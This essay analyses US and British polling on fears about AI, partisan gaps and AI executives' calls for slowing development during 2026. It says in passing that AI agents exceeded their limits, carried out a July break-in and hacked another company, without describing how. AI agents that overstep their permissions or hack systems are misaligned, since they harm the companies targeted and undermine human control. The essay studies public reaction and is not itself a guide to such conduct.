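Our World in Data notes that long-run, comparable data on opinions about AI are rare because most surveys record a single moment. Publication dates can also mislead readers about when opinions were measured. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) came out in August, but its interviews took place from 22 to 28 June.

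Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reports that nearly four in ten adults in a survey by Gallup and Bentley University thought AI did more harm than good, up from 31 percent a year earlier. Confidence fell especially among adults under 30, where the share who trusted businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly dropped from 30 to 20 percent. This survey is also easy to misread as a reaction to the break-in. The results came out in late July, so Gallup probably finished most or all of its interviews before the break-in was news. Something other than rogue agents must have caused most of the change, and worries about jobs are an obvious candidate.

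Comparing different pollsters is no better. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 59 percent of voters in a January Fox News poll thought AI was moving too quickly. In a YouGov (2026) poll from 9 to 11 May, 71 percent of adults thought so, and in the AP-NORC poll in late September, 64 percent did. A journalist could therefore report that alarm had risen by 5 points since January or fallen by 7 since May.

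Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, offers the clearest comparison of opinion before and after the incidents. Fifty-three percent of adults thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, and 34 percent thought the reverse. The pollsters describe this as "little changed" from March, when they had reported that a growing number of people saw more harm than good. Opinion on this question therefore worsened before the incidents and barely changed over the months in which they happened.

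A small effect could still have gone undetected. The margin of error on a change between two separate samples of 1,000 people is more than 4 percentage points. The question was also about daily life, and someone can become afraid that AI will escape human control without expecting it to make their own daily life worse.

The same poll suggests that the incidents may not have dominated people's thinking about the danger. Seventy-three percent of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. But when asked which worried them more, 52 percent chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent chose AI agents acting on their own, although the most prominent incidents of the preceding summer had involved agents exceeding their limits.

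Since March, Reuters/Ipsos has asked people whether AI has a negative effect on society. The share who said yes rose from 36 percent in August to 39 percent in September, the highest so far. If the August sample was as large as the September one, the margin of error on this change is about 4 points, so the rise could be due to chance. Both polls also came after the July break-in, so the change between them is a better measure of the effect of September's warnings than of the break-in.

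### Fear of extinction over three years

YouGov's question about extinction goes back furthest. On 3 April 2023, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 Americans how concerned they were that AI would end the human race, and 46 percent said very or somewhat. When YouGov (2023) asked again that November, 43 percent did. The figure had fallen to 36 percent by the end of 2024, according to MarketingProfs' *How concerned are Americans about AI*. YouGov reports that it then rose between March 2025 and a later poll that year, well before any of the 2026 incidents.

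AI became much more capable between April 2023 and the end of 2024, yet concern fell by about 10 points. The first poll took place days after the open letter asking for a six-month pause had put the danger in the headlines. Public concern may therefore follow warnings more closely than the technology itself, and fade when the warnings stop. If so, the polls from September 2026 may have been taken at another peak.

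The wording of YouGov's question also makes it hard to tell why answers change. People can be very concerned about the *possibility* of extinction while thinking it highly unlikely, just as parents worry about kidnappers. So when concern rises, people may have raised their estimates of the risk, or they may only be thinking about it more. No pollster appears to have asked the public for a numerical estimate both shortly before and shortly after July 2026.

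Early in 2026 YouGov asked a similar question about "a technology" instead of AI, and its *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* gives the result as 41 percent. That figure is no use as a baseline, because some respondents may have been thinking of nuclear weapons or engineered viruses.

Single polls can at least show what people believed after the incidents. In an October ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll, 73 percent of Americans saw a high risk of AI hacking into secure computer systems, but only 33 percent saw a high risk of human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. At least 40 percent therefore saw a high risk of hacking but not of extinction. These people accept that AI can do what the agents did in July, but they don't take it as a sign of the high extinction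 risk that worries many safety researchers.

### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

An earlier event allows a better comparison. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, put identical questions to elected officials of counties, towns and townships in spring 2022 and again in spring 2023. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys. There were 524 officials in the first and 504 in the second. The margins in this table follow from the sample sizes:

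| Opinion | 2022 | 2023 | Change in points | Margin of error on the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The government should regulate AI (all officials) | 56% | 74% | +18 | ±6 |
| The same, Republicans only | 43% | 68% | +25 | ±8 |
| The same, Democrats only | 75% | 84% | +9 | ±8 |
| AI's overall effect until 2100 will be negative | 35% | 55% | +20 | ±6 |
| AI's overall effect until 2100 will be positive | 37% | 22% | −15 | ±5 |

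Officials became more pessimistic about AI and more supportive of regulating it, and both changes were far too large to be due to chance. This is what one would expect if beliefs about AI shape attitudes to regulating it. But Hatz and colleagues drew a new sample each year, so they can't show that the officials who became more pessimistic were the same ones who came to support regulation. They also acknowledge that other events that year may have contributed to the changes.

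Greater pessimism may not fully explain why the officials' support for regulation rose. When researchers gave people an article about AI's dangers, opinions of AI changed several times as much as support for regulation did. Among the officials, support for regulation rose about as much as pessimism, though the comparison is rough because the two studies used different scales. The number of AI bills in Congress also rose from 88 in 2022 to 181 in 2023, which would have made regulation look like a normal response to AI for politicians.

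Officials differed by party more on AI policy than on what they expected from AI. Democrats and Republicans mostly agreed about what it would do to the country, but Democrats were more supportive of nearly every policy to deal with it.

ChatGPT's release also differed in kind from the incidents of 2026. It showed that AI was more capable than most people had thought, which bears on the first premise of the argument for existential risk, whereas the break-ins bear on whether people can keep AI under control. The officials were also asked about regulation in general, so some who agreed that the government should regulate AI may have been thinking of privacy rules, which 80 percent of the officials supported.

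British polls show a similar jump at the same time. In 2016, 5 percent of Britons named robots or AI among the three most likely causes of human extinction, according to YouGov (2023), and in 2023 the figure rose by about 10 points. More capable chatbots and the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction had both appeared that spring. The pattern recurred in September 2026, when YouGov published *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* after a week of public warnings. In both years, the warnings and the events that prompted them came too close together for a poll to separate their effects.

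### A growing gap between left and right

Hatz and colleagues expected further jumps in support for regulation as AI advances, and hoped that the parties were drawing together. On existential risk, Americans seem to have drawn apart. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, from September 2026, gives these figures for concern that AI will end humanity:

| | 2023 | 2026 |
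|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 42% | 61% |
| Conservatives | 45% | 44% |

Even if each poll included only 300 liberals, the margin of error on the change among them would be about 8 points, so a 19-point rise is very unlikely to be chance. Liberals and conservatives have lived through the same incidents and advances in AI. If these events had simply persuaded people that the risk was greater, both groups should have become more worried.

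Political leaders are one possible explanation. Hatz and colleagues cite research suggesting that once an issue divides the parties, people tend to follow their own party's politicians and pay less attention to the arguments. When Republican officials grew much more supportive of regulation in 2023, no Republican president was opposing it. In 2026 President Trump dismissed the warnings about AI, while Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on superintelligence.

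However, conservative leaders did not all agree with Trump. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* reports that Sanders appeared at a Washington forum in September with Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser who also wants federal action. Liberals may also be more worried because they trust the Trump administration less than Biden's to keep AI under control, which has little to do with party messages. Since YouGov's comparison spans three years, the gap could have opened long before July 2026.

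Other polls from that autumn also show the partisan gap, though its size varies with the question. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. In the ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll, 40 percent of Democrats and 24 percent of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction.

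The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) describes a Politico survey of 2,064 adults, conducted from 13 to 15 September, that grouped people by their 2024 vote. On both the left and the right, 17 percent thought that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. But 58 percent on the left wanted to pause AI development, compared with 44 percent on the right. Among all adults, 48 percent favoured a pause and 31 percent wanted development to continue.

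Pollsters could test the influence of leaders if a prominent one changed sides. If Trump endorsed a slowdown in a week without a new incident, and conservatives then became more worried, they would probably be following him. If liberals became less supportive of a slowdown at the same time, the evidence for his influence would be stronger.

### Company leaders who called for a slower pace

On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The Blaze reports that it came after several current and former Anthropic employees had warned that AI could kill everyone. The idea had been circulating since July, when an employees' letter used a similar title, *Pacing the Frontier*.

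The news agency ANI reported that Amodei proposed three steps: independent evaluators working inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first on its own. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to match that commitment. Elon Musk posted, "Dario is right."

All three already knew about the risk. Amodei and Altman had both signed the 2023 statement on extinction, and Musk had signed that year's letter asking for a six-month pause. They may have come to expect the danger sooner. Amodei wrote in the essay that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". Someone who has long put the risk at 20 percent can become much keener on restraint if they start to expect the danger in the next few years rather than the distant future.

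Amodei may also have changed his mind about whether restraint would work. He promised to take only one step alone, the one that does not depend on anyone else, and left the two that would slow progress to joint action. This is consistent with still thinking that stopping alone would achieve little, but beginning to think that rivals might stop together. Musk already thought a pause desirable but unrealistic in 2023, so to welcome the essay he needed only some hope that other companies would go along with it, not a higher estimate of the risk.

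Incentives changed at the same time. After July, AI companies faced lost trust, possible lawsuits and worried staff. A slowdown that applies to everyone hurts each company less than stopping alone, and may also help them avoid stricter laws. These motives and a sincere fear of catastrophe would produce much the same statements, so we can't tell from the statements alone which mattered more.

Sacrifices are better evidence of sincerity than statements. OpenAI gave up a release and, as Pointer notes, postponed its plans to sell shares to the public this year. This counts against the theory that companies talk of a slowdown mainly to look good to investors before going public, although OpenAI might have had to wait anyway because its agents had just hacked another company. An Anthropic researcher went further and resigned in September, saying that AI might wipe out humanity. Someone who gives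 up a well-paid job has less to gain from exaggerating the danger than someone who runs the company. The Straits Times reports that his colleague Evan Hubinger, who stayed, put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within ten years at more than 10 percent.

Critics of the AI companies disagree about what the companies' motives imply. At the September forum, Sanders said that a handful of the richest people were making almost all the decisions about AI, and that their chief goal was more wealth and power. He wants the law to decide the matter because he doesn't trust the companies, but he did not conclude that the danger was invented. Senator Chris Van Hollen also called for mandatory safeguards and a testing regime. On this view, it hardly matters whether Amodei is sincere, because a company can drop a voluntary promise whenever it wants.

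Much of the public shares that distrust. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 74 percent said they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 86 percent wanted companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. So distrust of the people who give the warnings does not stop Americans from supporting restraint, and it may be one reason they want rules the companies can't change.

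### Zuckerberg and Trump

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied on 15 September that the industry did not need to slow down together. According to ETV Bharat, he pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns. He accepts that a model can be too risky to release on schedule, but seems to think each company can judge this for itself. That argument works better for a flaw that the developer can find and fix than for a race in which every company fears falling behind. His remarks don't show how likely he thinks an existential catastrophe is. If Meta hopes to catch up with the leading companies, it also has less reason than they do to want everyone to stay in their present positions.

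Trump has given two reasons for opposing a slowdown. He has called the warnings about AI a "hoax", according to The Pulse of NH, and he argues that the United States must keep its lead over China. The incidents did not lead him to withdraw either reason, but they may have made him more willing to accept a milder measure. In late September he met technology leaders at the White House, and major AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal and external reviews. The accord resembles mandatory safety testing but is not legally binding, and it lets the companies decide how fast to develop AI.

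His political incentives conflict. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55 percent thought slowing AI development would be good and 13 percent thought it would be bad, and most adults in the AP-NORC poll disapproved of his handling of AI. But Republicans are less worried than other Americans, so the voters he depends on most are putting less pressure on him. Even if another incident convinced him that the warnings were true, he could still oppose a slowdown unless he believed China would slow down too.
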